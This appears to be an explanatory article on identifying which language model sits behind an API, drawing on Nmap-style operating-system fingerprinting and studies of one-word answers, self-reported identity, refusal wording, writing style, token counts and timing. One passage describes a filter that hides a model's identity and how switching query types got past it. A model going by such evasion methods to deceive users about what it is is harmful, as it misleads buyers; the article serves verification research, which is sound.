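# Identifying the language model behind an API from its responses

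## How an operating system is identified from its packets, and what a language-model API shows

Language-model fingerprinting tries to identify which language model wrote a set of answers, using only the answers. Most people who use large language models don't have a copy of the model. They send text to an application programming interface (API), a network service that accepts requests from other programs, and get back text labeled with a model's name. The seller supplies that name, and the buyer usually can't check it directly. Network engineers faced a similar problem in the 1990s and found that they could often identify a remote computer's operating system from how its network software answered unusual packets. Researchers now ask whether answers can identify a language model in the same way, and whether they can show that a seller serves the model it advertises, that one model descends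 from another, or that one model was trained on another's text.

### What the standards fix and what they leave open

Computers on the internet exchange data in packets. Each packet begins with headers, which contain fields for addresses, counters and one-bit flags. The Internet Protocol (IP) gets a packet from one machine to another, and the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) makes a reliable connection out of many packets. Engineers publish the rules for both in numbered documents called Requests for Comments (RFCs), which serve as the internet's standards. Different teams wrote the network software, or "TCP/IP stack", of Windows, Solaris and Linux from the same RFCs. Their versions differ in small ways that anyone at the other end of a connection can measure.

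A TCP connection opens with three packets. The client sends one with the SYN flag (for "synchronize"), the server answers with SYN and ACK ("acknowledge"), and the client returns an ACK. Each program on the server waits for connection requests at a numbered port. A port is open if a program is waiting at it and closed otherwise.

The TCP standard gives programmers no choice on many points, so systems that follow it look alike on those points. *RFC 9293*, which replaced the original standard, RFC 793, in 2022, requires every sender to compute a checksum and every receiver to check it. Senders must also set the header's reserved bits to zero, and every implementation must support three header options, including the one that announces the largest segment of data a machine will accept.

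The standards leave other details to programmers. The 16-bit window field gives the number of bytes a machine will accept, but the standard doesn't set its value at the start of a connection. Several options, such as timestamps, are recommended but not required. RFC 793 doesn't require the options to be in any particular order, as the documentation of the network scanner Nmap points out, so implementations often use their own. The IP header also contains a counter called the time to live. IANA's public registry of protocol values, *Internet Protocol Version 4 (IPv4) Parameters*, recommends a default of 64 for this counter, but many systems start from another number.

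Some operating systems also plainly violate the protocol standards. *Remote OS detection via TCP/IP Stack Fingerprinting* (Fyodor, 1998), in which Nmap's author described its new detection method, lists many examples. Linux before version 2.0.35 copied an undefined flag from the incoming packet into its reply. AIX, IBM's version of Unix, returned error messages with a length field that was 20 bytes too high.

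Differences that the standards allow can identify a system too, although short accounts of the technique often describe it as a search for errors in following them. AIX was the only system on which Fyodor had seen an initial window of 16,165 bytes, a size the standard allows. Solaris and Linux 2.1.122 returned the same options with the same values, but Solaris put the maximum segment size last and Linux put it first. The RFC Editor's current text describes fingerprinting as collecting the options present, their order, packet sizes, timing and other details left to the implementer. Arkin's Xprobe scanner tells operating systems apart by their replies to at most four packets, all of them valid.

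Differences that the standard permits may also last longer than bugs. In 1996 many systems derived from BSD Unix dropped a certain packet sent to an open port, although the standard required a reply. Modern systems rarely have this bug, according to Nmap's page on the scan that exploited it, *TCP Maimon Scan*. Programmers have much more reason to correct a fault than to reorder a list that works.

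### A FIN packet and a time to live of 57

The FIN flag means that the sender has no more data to send, so it belongs at the end of a connection. Suppose a tester sends a SYN to port 80 of a web server and gets a SYN/ACK back, which shows that the port is open. The tester then abandons that attempt and sends the same port a packet with only the FIN flag set, although no connection exists.

Under the standard published by the RFC Editor, a system receiving a packet on a listening port checks for a reset flag (RST), then ACK, then SYN, and each has its own rule. A packet with only the FIN flag set matches none of them, so the system drops it and sends nothing. If the port were closed, the correct response would be a reset.

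Fyodor found that Windows, Cisco equipment, IRIX, HP-UX and some others sent a reset from the open port anyway. Nmap's *TCP FIN, NULL, and Xmas Scans* lists Windows, many Cisco devices and IBM's OS/400 as major systems that do this, and adds that most Unix-based systems follow the rule and stay silent. A reset is more informative than silence because it suggests a system that breaks the rule, unless a device along the route sent it. Silence could come from any compliant system, or from a firewall that dropped the probe.

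Nmap tests this rule with a packet that has no flags set, which ends at the same final step. It then compares the response with its database entries for known operating systems. The entry for IRIX 6.2 to 6.4 that Fyodor printed in 1998 lists a reset as the expected response, while the entry for Mac OS X Server 10.2.8 in Nmap's documentation lists no response.

The time to live field exists to stop packets from circling forever. Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Time to Live (TTL)* reprints the rule from RFC 1812 that each router must lower the field by at least one. A packet is discarded when the field reaches zero. Although nobody has made a mistake, the value on arrival depends on two unknowns, the number the sender started from and the distance the packet travelled.

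Suppose a packet arrives with a value of 57. According to *p0f v3* (Zalewski, 2012), the manual for another fingerprinting tool, almost all operating systems start at 64, 128 or 255, although very old versions of Windows sometimes used 32 and a few obscure systems use odd values such as 60. The packet could not have started at 32, which is below 57. It would have crossed 71 routers if it had started at 128 and 198 if it had started at 255, but targets are rarely more than 20 hops away, according to Nmap's documentation. So the packet probably started at 64, seven hops away, though it could have started at 60, three hops away. Nmap ignores a start of 60 because it is rare and cannot be reliably distinguished from 64. Nmap simply rounds the arriving value up to the next of 32, 64, 128 and 255.

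Nmap can sometimes measure the distance instead of guessing it. It sends a packet to a closed port using UDP, a simpler protocol than TCP, and the target's error message includes a copy of that packet as it arrived, with its reduced time to live. Nmap subtracts this value from the one it sent to get the number of hops, then adds the hops to the reply's time to live to calculate its original value. The result is wrong if the reply took more or fewer hops than the packet Nmap sent.

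Many operating systems send packets with a starting time-to-live (TTL) of 64, so that value alone leaves many candidates. Fingerprinting works because the TCP window size, the order of the TCP options and the response to a stray FIN packet each rule out different ones.

### Nmap's probes and its scored matching

Nmap collects these observations in one pass. It is an active tool that sends probes, which are queries meant to identify the system that answers them. According to its documentation, Nmap sends up to 16 probes designed to exploit ambiguities in the RFCs.

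| Packets | What Nmap sends | What it examines in the replies |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | SYN packets to an open port, 100 milliseconds apart, with varying options | Sequence numbers, timestamps, option order, window sizes |
| 2 | Echo requests ("pings"), one with an invalid code | Whether the target copies the invalid code |
| 1 | A SYN that offers congestion notification, with a reserved bit set | Whether the target supports the feature or merely echoes the bits |
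| 3 | To an open port: no flags; SYN, FIN, URG and PSH together; ACK alone | Whether a reply comes, and its flags, window and options |
| 3 | To a closed port: SYN; ACK; FIN, PSH and URG together | The same fields |
| 1 | A UDP packet of 300 letters "C" to a closed port | How accurately the error message quotes the packet |

The spacing of the first six packets matters because some of the values depend on time. For each new TCP connection, the server generates an initial sequence number and numbers the bytes it sends from there. Nmap takes the differences between successive initial sequence numbers and computes their greatest common divisor. If the differences were 64,000, 128,000 and 192,000, the divisor would be 64,000, the step that many older machines use. Other systems generate random increments. Fyodor found network hubs and laser printers that used the same number every time.

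The UDP packet reveals some odd faults. Nmap sets the packet's identification number to 0x1042 if the operating system Nmap runs on allows it, and some HP and Xerox printers return the number with its two bytes swapped, as 0x4210.

Nmap writes the results as a fingerprint, a few lines of abbreviated test names and values, and compares it with a database of fingerprints from known systems. The database held just over 450 entries in 2000 and, according to Nmap's *OS Detection*, now holds more than 2,600. Users supply many of them. When Nmap finds no match under good conditions, it prints the fingerprint with a request to submit it if the user is certain what the system is.

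A stored entry has to allow for variation among machines running the same system. Some Windows XP machines answer the first probe with a window of 62,500 bytes and others with 64,240, perhaps because of the network driver or the amount of memory. The entry can list both values and still exclude the other 65,534 possible ones. According to Nmap's documentation, a single release can produce different fingerprints depending on drivers, patches, processor, memory and user settings, and "sometimes the fingerprints differ for no discernible reason". Different versions can also share a fingerprint. If a vendor ships a new version with the old network code, both versions match one entry, and Nmap prints a result such as "Sun Solaris 9 or 10". In 1998 Fyodor could distinguish Linux 2.0.30 from 2.0.31 but could not tell Windows 95, 98 and NT apart.

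An exact match on every test is too much to expect, so Nmap keeps score. Nmap's *OS Matching Algorithms* gives the calculation. Each test carries a number of points. Nmap goes through a stored entry test by test, skips any test that the entry or the target lacks, and computes

score = points for the tests that match ÷ points for all the tests compared.

In a reduced comparison with only 13 tests, Nmap's example weights give 20 points to each of six option tests, 15 to each of six window tests, and 100 to the test for congestion notification, for a total of 310. A target that matches an entry on everything except its first window size scores 295 out of 310, or 95%. If all six window sizes differ, it scores 220, or 71%. Nmap prints perfect matches first and may offer very close ones as guesses.

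Nmap's score is a share of points. Fyodor (2007) told a user in *Match Points Question* that he had chosen the point values himself and had been adjusting them according to what seemed to work. A score of 95% therefore does not mean that Nmap is right 95 times in 100, although the documentation describes the score as a probability of a match.

For IPv6, the newer version of the Internet Protocol, Nmap uses a statistical classifier trained on labelled fingerprints. The classifier always ranks some known system highest, even when the machine's actual system is not in the database, and that score can be high by accident. So Nmap also measures novelty, the distance between the new fingerprint and the average fingerprint of the proposed class, scaled by how much each feature normally varies. It reports a match only if the novelty is below 15 and the best score leads the next by at least 10%. In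 a test against a Mac running OS X 10.6.8, the correct class scored 61% with a novelty of 1.00, while the runner-up scored 10% with a novelty of 18.04.

### Listening, and disguise

Zalewski's p0f only reads existing traffic and sends no packets of its own. Often it needs just a single SYN. It examines the order of the packet's options, the relation between the maximum segment size and the window size, the time to live, and about a dozen quirks such as non-zero values in fields that should be zero. It records the time to live as a sum, so "54+10" means that the packet arrived with a value of 54 after an estimated 10 hops, which implies a starting value of 64. A passive tool works where a firewall blocks Nmap's probes or where probing would set off alarms. But according to Nmap's documentation, it has to accept whatever traffic comes along and cannot send a FIN to an open port to see how the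 system responds.

Both tools exist partly because a computer's own description of itself is poor evidence. Many servers of the 1990s sent every client a banner that named the operating system, and Fyodor remarked that an administrator could trivially falsify it. Low-level packet behaviour is harder to falsify, but people have done it. Smart, Malan and Jahanian (2000), in *Defeating TCP/IP Stack Fingerprinting*, placed a gateway in front of a group of machines. The gateway put TCP options into one standard order and discarded probes that did not begin with a proper handshake. Nmap correctly identified a machine running FreeBSD 2.2.8 without the gateway, but returned 14 wrong guesses with it. A Linux program, IP Personality, made Nmap report whatever operating system the administrator had picked.

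These disguises work against a particular set of tests. Smart and colleagues did not claim a general defence against probes that measure timing, such as those that test how a machine recovers from a lost packet. In 2000, a message on the Nmap Announce mailing list called complete concealment "basically unachievable", because a skilled attacker can use tests the disguise does not cover.

Equipment between the tester and the target can distort the results even when no one intends it to. A firewall that forwards web requests to a Windows server may answer the low-level probes itself, in which case Nmap correctly identifies the firewall but provides no information about the server's network software. In 2008, Nmap's developers removed two tests of a header field whose values differed between operating systems, because machines along the route kept rewriting the field. Detection improved afterward.

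### What stands behind a language-model API

A language model takes a piece of text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. It does this using its weights, which are numbers that its developer adjusted during training. A large model has many billions of them. Some developers publish the weights of their models for anyone to download, and these are called "open-weight" models. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell only the model's answers.

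Models read and write in tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. A program called the tokenizer cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number. Developers build their tokenizers separately, so the word "fingerprinting" might be two tokens for one model and four for another.

To produce an answer, the model assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary, the server picks one token, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The picking is called sampling, and it usually involves chance. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, the server draws it with probability

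*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*),

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that the operator or the user controls. Suppose only two tokens are in play and their scores differ by 1. At a temperature of 1 the server picks the stronger token 73% of the time. At 0.5 the share rises to 88%, and at 2 it falls to 62%. At zero, where the formula breaks down, servers simply take the token with the highest score. Above zero, one answer is one draw, and a tester may have to repeat a question many times to see the probabilities behind it.

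Operators usually put a set of instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message, and users rarely see it. A bank might instruct a model to discuss only bank accounts and to introduce itself as Penny. If a tester then asks the model for its name, it answers "Penny" because of the bank's instructions, so the answer doesn't help identify the model's weights.

A model accepts a single sequence of tokens, so the server has to join the system prompt, the user's messages and the earlier answers, and mark where each one starts. The format for doing this is called the chat template. Developers train each model with a particular template, and a host that applies the wrong one can get noticeably worse answers even with the correct weights.

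Many current models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate working before answering. The API may show this working, summarise it or hide it. Switching the mode on or off, or changing how much working the model may write, alters the answers but not the weights.

Hosts can save money through quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the smaller version runs on cheaper hardware. Rounding the weights slightly changes the scores the model gives to tokens, which can reverse the order of two tokens that were nearly tied. Different chips can have a similar but milder effect, because they round intermediate results differently. Whether a 4-bit copy counts as "the same model" depends on what the seller promised.

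Serving settings are everything besides the weights and prompts that affects the answers, such as temperature, reasoning mode, numerical precision, chat template and hardware. The buyer can set a few of them, and the host controls the rest.

An endpoint is a network address that serves answers from a model under a stated name. The model's developer may run it, but other companies also host open-weight models, and resellers sell access they buy from others. Routers pass each request to one of several hosts based on price, speed or availability, and some also choose the model. Two requests sent to the same endpoint a minute apart may therefore reach copies with different settings, or different models. A tester who pools the answers could end up measuring an average of two systems that doesn't match either one well.

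An API shows very little of this machinery. A typical response contains the answer, the name of the model, a count of the tokens used and a short code for why the answer stopped. Some APIs also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, but many do not. The operator's software fills in the model name as ordinary text, so the name is no more reliable than a server's banner.

### Four questions about one endpoint

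Language-model fingerprinting uses the vocabulary of operating-system fingerprinting with small changes, and one of its tools, LLMmap, takes its name from Nmap. A probe is a query sent to a system in order to identify it. A fingerprint is a set of measured response features that differs between models and stays similar for the same model. A reference profile is a set of stored responses from a known model, which a tester compares with responses from the unknown model. Testers mostly want to know an operating system's name and version, but there are four separate things to find out about a language model, and an invented example shows how they differ.

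A reseller offers an endpoint under the name Alder but sends the requests to a model called Birch. A small company made Birch by downloading Cedar, an open-weight model, and training it further on half a million answers it had collected from Dogwood, whose developer keeps the weights private.

Identification means deciding which of many candidate models produced the answers. If the true model is Birch, a tester can identify it only with a reference profile of Birch. Closed-set identification assumes that the true model is among the candidates, so if the tester has profiles of only Alder, Cedar and Dogwood, it will wrongly name one of them. Open-set identification allows the answer "none of these", as Nmap's novelty check does.

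Verification means deciding whether an endpoint serves the one model it claims to. Here the answer is no. The tester must compare the endpoint's answers with those of a trustworthy copy of Alder, but does not need to know that Birch exists. The result does not identify the model the reseller is running. It also depends on the claim, so the same endpoint with the same weights would have passed if the reseller had sold the model as Birch.

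Lineage is the descent of one model's weights from another's. Birch descends from Cedar because it was made by fine-tuning Cedar, that is, by training Cedar's existing weights further on new data. Selling Birch under another name doesn't change its lineage. Cedar's developer may care about this even if the reseller's customers do not, for example because Cedar's licence requires credit.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Dogwood was Birch's teacher. The company that made Birch had access only to Dogwood's text, never its weights, so a search for inherited weights would find Cedar but miss Dogwood.

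A tester starts from the answers without knowing this history. Suppose the endpoint's answers resemble Dogwood's. The reseller might be passing requests to Dogwood, running a fine-tuned version of Dogwood's weights, if those had leaked, or running a student model trained on Dogwood's text, as Birch was. To tell these apart, the tester needs features of the answers that Dogwood, a fine-tuned version and a student do not all share.

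## Which features of a model's answers can identify it

The hope of identifying a model from features of its answers comes from a comparison with operating systems. The comparison rests on five premises: different teams write different implementations, each implementation behaves in much the same way wherever it runs, a few probes reveal the differences, someone has already recorded how the candidates respond, and the target's owner has not disguised it. If all five are true of language models, a tester can put a few questions to an endpoint, compare the answers with stored profiles and name the model.

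### How far the comparison holds

Each developer chooses its own tokenizer, training text and training methods, and the resulting differences between models show even in trivial answers. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for one-word answers to ten small tasks, such as naming a random number or city, in each of four languages. Bruckner then split each model's answers to each question in half and compared the halves by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. The median divergence was 0.075 between halves from the same model and 0.489 between halves from different models.

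The differences between models also persist across hosts, though less clearly. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many hosts, served 31 of these models through at least two of them. Averaged over all the questions, the same model at two hosts differed by a median of 0.227, compared with 0.140 for two halves of one model's answers and 0.463 for different models. In 10 of the 34 comparisons between hosts, the same model differed more than the closest 5% of pairs of different models did. Some hosts may have been serving something other than the model they named, so these figures may understate how consistently the same weights answer across hosts. Time seems to matter less. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked 14 models the same one-word questions again after gaps of up to three months, and their most common answers matched on 89% of the questions.

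A few questions can be enough if the tester chooses them well. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, set two requirements for a query *q*. Different models *v* and *v′* should give answers that are far apart, so the tester wants a large value of

E[*d*(answer of *v* to *q*, answer of *v′* to *q*)],

where *d* is a distance between answers and E is the average over pairs of models. One model's answers should also stay close together when the operator changes the set-up from *s* to *s′*, for example by rewriting the system prompt, so the tester wants a small value of

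E[*d*(answer of *v* to *q* under *s*, answer of *v* to *q* under *s′*)].

An answer helps identify a model if it differs from other models' answers but stays similar from run to run. Every model gives the same answer to "What is two plus two?", while a request for a poem produces different text on every run, even from the same model. Pasquini and colleagues searched about 50 promising queries for a combination that worked well together and chose eight. With those eight, they identified the right model out of 42 more than 95% of the time.

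Reference profiles are cheap to make. Bruckner's profiles of all 165 models cost $34.44, or about 21 cents per model. One version of LLMmap stores each model's signature in a database that users can extend without retraining the tool, much as Nmap's users submit new fingerprints. But testers can profile only models they can query, which excludes a company's unreleased models and private fine-tuned copies. Profiles also go out of date when a developer updates a model under the same name.

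The weakest premise is that nobody has disguised the target. Smart and colleagues had to build a special gateway to hide an operating system from Nmap, but one line in a system prompt gives a language model a new name. Pasquini and colleagues also tested a stronger disguise, a filter that scanned each answer for model names, vendor names and stock refusal phrases. It replaced any answer containing one with either a fixed sentence or an answer from a randomly chosen model. This cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half.

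The disguise failed when Pasquini and colleagues switched to types of query that the filter did not cover, and accuracy returned to about its earlier level. Even with 30 everyday requests, such as rewriting a sentence or finding synonyms, accuracy eventually reached 90%. The tester does have to build new profiles for new questions. But the result points to a difference from operating systems, because a vendor could put its TCP options in a standard order without customers noticing, whereas a language model's fingerprint is in the answers that customers pay for.

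### A consensus in place of a standard

Testers can compare each model's answers with those of all the others, since no standard specifies how a model must answer a prompt such as "Name a cheese." Network testers, by contrast, can recognise a system that breaks the TCP standard, which requires an open port to ignore a stray FIN packet.

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models 96 questions of this kind, usually eight times each, with no system prompt. The models often gave the same answer even though the questions allowed many others. They answered "oak" 95% of the time when asked for a tree, and "hammer" 95% of the time when asked for a tool. When asked to pick any word, they answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. For 28 of the 96 questions, one answer made up at least 80% of responses.

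Parikh scores each answer by its surprisal, a measure of how unexpected it is given the other models' answers:

surprisal = −log₂[(times other models gave this answer + 1) ÷ (all answers from other models + number of distinct answers)].

Suppose the other models gave 800 answers of 20 different kinds, and one word made up 760 of them. That word scores −log₂(761/820), or about 0.1 bits. An answer the others gave only three times scores −log₂(4/820), or 7.7 bits.

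A single unusual answer could be chance, so unusual answers are more useful for identifying a model when it repeats them. In all eight runs of each question, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered "gouda" when asked for a cheese and "mango" when asked for a fruit, where the usual answers are cheddar and apple. Even a repeated unusual answer may not be unique to one model, because models that avoid the most common answer tend to give the same second choice. Mango made up 77% of the fruit answers other than apple, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra also gave it every time.

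A consensus among models is a less exact reference than a standard, and it depends on which models the tester includes. Gouda is as correct an answer as cheddar, so developers have no reason to correct it, but they haven't promised to keep it either. The consensus was stable in Parikh's data, though. Parikh questioned 41 models in July 2026 and again in September and October, and the pooled answers from the two periods diverged by 0.031 bits per category, compared with 0.028 between random halves of the same runs.

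### Sampled answers and borrowed habits

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so its signature is a distribution over answers. Bruckner asked each model thirty times for a random number from 1 to 100. GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, Llama 3.3 mostly answered 53, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. A single answer of 42 therefore fits both GPT-4o and Qwen3-Max, but thirty in a row would point strongly to Qwen3-Max.

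Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, can also transfer the features that identify a model. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B on the same collection of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier could tell the two models' answers apart with 96.5% accuracy before the fine-tuning but only 59.8% after it, when guessing would give 50%. They then trained two identical copies of a third model, Qwen2.5 7B, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's. A classifier told the copies' answers apart with 98.9% accuracy.

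Shared quirks are weaker evidence of a common origin in language models than in network software. If two operating systems share a long list of quirks, shared code is a likely explanation. Two language models can have the same quirks because they learned from the same text, and models with a common ancestor can have quite different ones.

### What a model says about itself

The simplest probe is to ask "What model are you?" A model cannot look up the name on its own API. It can answer correctly if the system prompt gives its name, or if its developer trained it on examples that do. Otherwise it produces whatever name its training text made likely. Pasquini and colleagues listed 14 models that named the wrong model, family or maker, including these:

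| Model | Developer | What it claimed to be or to come from |
|---|---|---|
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | Upstage | GPT-3 |
| Phi-3-mini | Microsoft | GPT-4 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Alibaba | DeepMind |
| DeciLM-7B-instruct | Deci | MOSS, from Fudan University's language lab |
| Falcon-40B-instruct | Technology Innovation Institute | OpenAI |
| Aya-23-8B | Cohere | Coral, another Cohere model |

They attribute many such mistakes to training on other models' outputs, typically OpenAI's. Of the models they tested, only Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 gave its exact version.

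Some later models do better. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that four reasoning models (OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4) gave the correct family in 314 of 320 trials, but never the exact model.

Misleading questions can still lead a model to misidentify itself. Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, hid the identity question inside stories, unrelated questions and pictures, and followed up on evasive answers as many as three times. The 16 models directly claimed a wrong identity in 0% to 82% of conversations, depending on the model. The rate was lower in newer versions, falling from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus, and from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for Kimi K2.6. Krishna and Jain wrote these prompts to produce errors, so a user who asks directly would probably see fewer.

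Comparing a model's claim about its identity with stored profiles is more useful than believing it, because even a wrong answer can identify a model that gives it consistently. Phi-3-mini claimed to be GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly called itself Phi, so their answers distinguish the two models. Google's Gemma models refused to answer, using a sentence about protecting their "internal architecture" that Pasquini and colleagues saw from no other model. "Who created you?" was the best question of this type because system prompts changed its answer less than the answer to "What's your name?"

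### Refusals and odd input

Ordinary text has no formal syntax to break, so the nearest equivalent to Nmap's odd packets is a question that developers have trained their models to treat specially. Most developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but the wording of the refusals varies between models. In an example from Pasquini and colleagues, Mixtral 8x7B restated the harmful task in its answer and GPT-4o did not. This training usually takes priority over an operator's instructions, so the wording stays fairly stable under different system prompts. Questions such as "Is climate change real?" also get predictable answers, which are longer than refusals and so give the tester more text to compare.

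Some odd inputs exploit gaps in a model's training. When a prompt mixes languages, as in "Bonjour, how are you doing today? ¿Qué tal?", one model may reply in English and another in Spanish. Random strings of letters were poor at distinguishing models on their own, but adding them to a varied set of queries could improve the results. A few tokens, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" in older ChatGPT models, occur so rarely in training that a model handles them erratically. Such a token could help identify a model's tokenizer, but Pasquini and colleagues left these tokens out of LLMmap because nobody had established how reliably they work.

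An operator can easily hide refusals, as the filter with its list of stock phrases showed. Refusals may also come from a separate safety filter that the host runs to block requests before the model receives them. The tester then measures the safety filter instead of the model, as Nmap sometimes identifies a firewall instead of the server behind it. Bruckner left refusal rates out of the fingerprint so that changes in safety filtering would not affect it.

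### "Random" choices and one-word defaults

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and different models are bad at it in different ways. Entropy measures how much variety a distribution contains:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answer *i*. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fair choice among 100 numbers has 6.64 bits. In Bruckner's data, one model's answers to one question in one language had a median entropy of 1.00 bit, and the most common answer had a median share of 0.71. The typical choice therefore contained about as much variety as a coin toss, although nearly all the questions allowed many more than two answers.

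Jensen–Shannon divergence builds on entropy. For two distributions *P* and *Q*, it is the entropy of their average minus the average of their entropies:

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = *H*((*P* + *Q*)/2) − (*H*(*P*) + *H*(*Q*))/2.

Suppose a tester asks two models to flip a coin, and one always answers heads while the other answers heads half the time. Averaging their answer distributions gives 75% heads, which has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The models' own entropies are 0 and 1 bit, which average 0.5, so the divergence is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits.

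Word frequency alone does not explain these habits. In only 14 of the census's 96 categories was the top answer also the most common word among all the answers given. Carrot made up 92% of the vegetable answers, while potato, a more common word, accounted for only 4 of 828. Parikh traced much of the agreement to supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which developers train a model on example answers. The stages can be compared in OLMo 3.1 32B, because its developer publishes a copy from each one. The model gave the census's top answer 23% of the time before fine-tuning and 54% after, with little change in later stages. It chose "serendipity" in none of 199 attempts before fine-tuning and 27 of 198 after. Part of the increase comes from the model learning to answer questions at all, since the earlier copy already ranked many of the popular answers first.

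A question that every model answers the same way can't tell them apart, but a tester can sometimes fix it by removing the shared answer from the options. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) offered four models a list of shapes for a board-game token, and all four chose "meeple", a small wooden figure, 20 times out of 20. With meeple off the list, GPT-5.6 Luna nearly always chose the knight, Claude Sonnet 5 the thimble, Gemini 3.7 Flash the cone and Kimi K2.6 the car.

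One-word habits depend heavily on how the tester asks. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, repeated 31 of the census questions but requested the reply in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. Of 144 stable departures from the consensus, 76 (53%) changed significantly, mostly back towards the common answer. New habits also appeared, such as Claude Fable 5 always answering "cerulean" for a colour in JSON when it never did in ordinary chat. Asked for a fruit in JSON, GPT-5.6 Terra switched from mango to apple in all 20 runs, while Fable 5 kept mango in 19, so the JSON version separated two models that the plain version could not. A tester therefore has to collect the reference profile and the endpoint's answers in the same format.

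Reasoning mode and temperature also affect a model's answers. Of 25 models in the census that allowed users to turn reasoning off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on. Lowering the temperature removes much of the variety that distinguishes some models. Testers cannot always control the temperature, because 47 of the 105 routes to a model ignored a requested temperature of zero. Bruckner excluded models that always reason before answering, so the figures of 0.075 and 0.489 do not cover them.

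### Writing style

Longer answers carry much more information than single words. Sun and colleagues collected 11,000 answers to the same prompts from each of five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each model, and it correctly identified the source of 97.1% of the remaining answers, compared with 20% for guessing. To find where the models' answers differed, they altered the answers and retrained the classifier.

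| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Answers translated into Chinese by another model | 91.8% |
| Answers paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| The words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9% |
| Only the formatting, such as headings, bold text and lists | 73.1% |
| One-paragraph summaries by another model | 58.1% |
| The letters in random order | 39.1% |

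Word choice provides most of the information that identifies a model. ChatGPT tended to use "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude tended to use "according to" and "based on". A classifier given only the first token of each answer was about 50% accurate. The models also differ in what they include, since translating the answers would otherwise have lowered accuracy more. Sun and colleagues retrained the classifier for each row, so the figures show how much identifying information remains after each change. A classifier trained only on original answers might do much worse on paraphrased ones.

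Operators' settings barely affect a model's style. Sun and colleagues tried to tell apart answers that Llama 3.1 8B had produced with different sampling methods, and their accuracy never exceeded 60% on any pair, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy in identifying four open-weight models fell from 96.3% to 93.0% when the models were told to stay under 100 words, and to 91.4% when they were told to avoid formatting. Style also suits passive testing, because a tester can collect ordinary answers without sending special probes, as p0f does with packets.

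The method is less accurate for closely related models, falling to 59.8% for four sizes of Qwen2.5, where guessing would give 25%. It also misleads when the true source is missing from the training data. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. An investigator who didn't know about Grok could have taken that as strong evidence that the endpoint was serving ChatGPT.

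### Billed token counts

Most APIs charge by the token and report how many tokens they counted in the user's message. The count depends on the model's tokenizer and on any text the host adds, such as chat template markers or a hidden system prompt. If two endpoints use the same tokenizer but add different fixed text, their counts should differ by the same amount for every message.

In *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, Chen (2026) tested whether token counts could show that two endpoints serve models from the same family. Chen sent 30 texts, including Chinese, source code and emoji, to both endpoints in a pair and compared their token counts for each text. The pair's score was the share of texts with the most common difference in count. For example, if one endpoint counts 12, 30 and 51 tokens for three texts and the other counts 15, 33 and 54, the difference is always 3, so the score is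 1. If the last count were 60, the score would be two-thirds.

Chen first ran the test on 12 pairs to choose a threshold. Every same-family pair scored at least 0.79 and no unrelated pair scored above 0.53, so a threshold of 0.725 separated the two groups. Chen then applied the same threshold, unchanged, to 12 new pairs. Only six of them returned enough data in all three repeats, a coverage of 50%. The test recognised two of the four same-family pairs among these six, a sensitivity of 50%, and classified both unrelated pairs correctly.

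With only four pairs, the true sensitivity could plausibly lie anywhere from 15% to 85%. In the two failures, a pair of Qwen 3.8 models scored 0.54 and a pair of DeepSeek V4 models scored 0.43, so models with the same family name can produce quite different counts. Chen could not determine whether the tokenizer, the template or the hosts' accounting caused the differences. Data were missing because some endpoints limited the number of requests and the Gemini endpoints returned normal answers without any count.

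Token counts are better evidence of which tokenizer a model uses than of which family it belongs to. Parikh examined an endpoint that was advertised as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick but whose answers identified it as Google's Gemma 4. It billed 20, 43 and 24 tokens for three messages, the same as other hosts billed for Gemma 4 31B. Other hosts of Maverick billed 15, 40 and 21. Fixed hidden text before Maverick's input would add the same number of tokens to each message, so it would not explain differences of 5, 3 and 3.

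Input token counts can also reveal hidden text added to the prompt. The same one-line question used 1,247 input tokens on Grok 4.7 and 12 on GPT-4o, a gap too large for different tokenizers to explain. But a low count does not rule out added text. Five models in Parikh's tests correctly gave the current date, which someone must have supplied, although the API billed only 11 or 12 tokens for the question. A dishonest reseller could also falsify the count as easily as the model's name.

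### Time between tokens

Many APIs stream answers, sending each piece as the model produces it. The time between tokens depends partly on the model, since larger models need more computation per token. In *LLMs Have Rhythm*, Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to recognise 16 small models and 10 proprietary ones from these timings. The method works on encrypted traffic because an observer who cannot read the text can still see when packets arrive.

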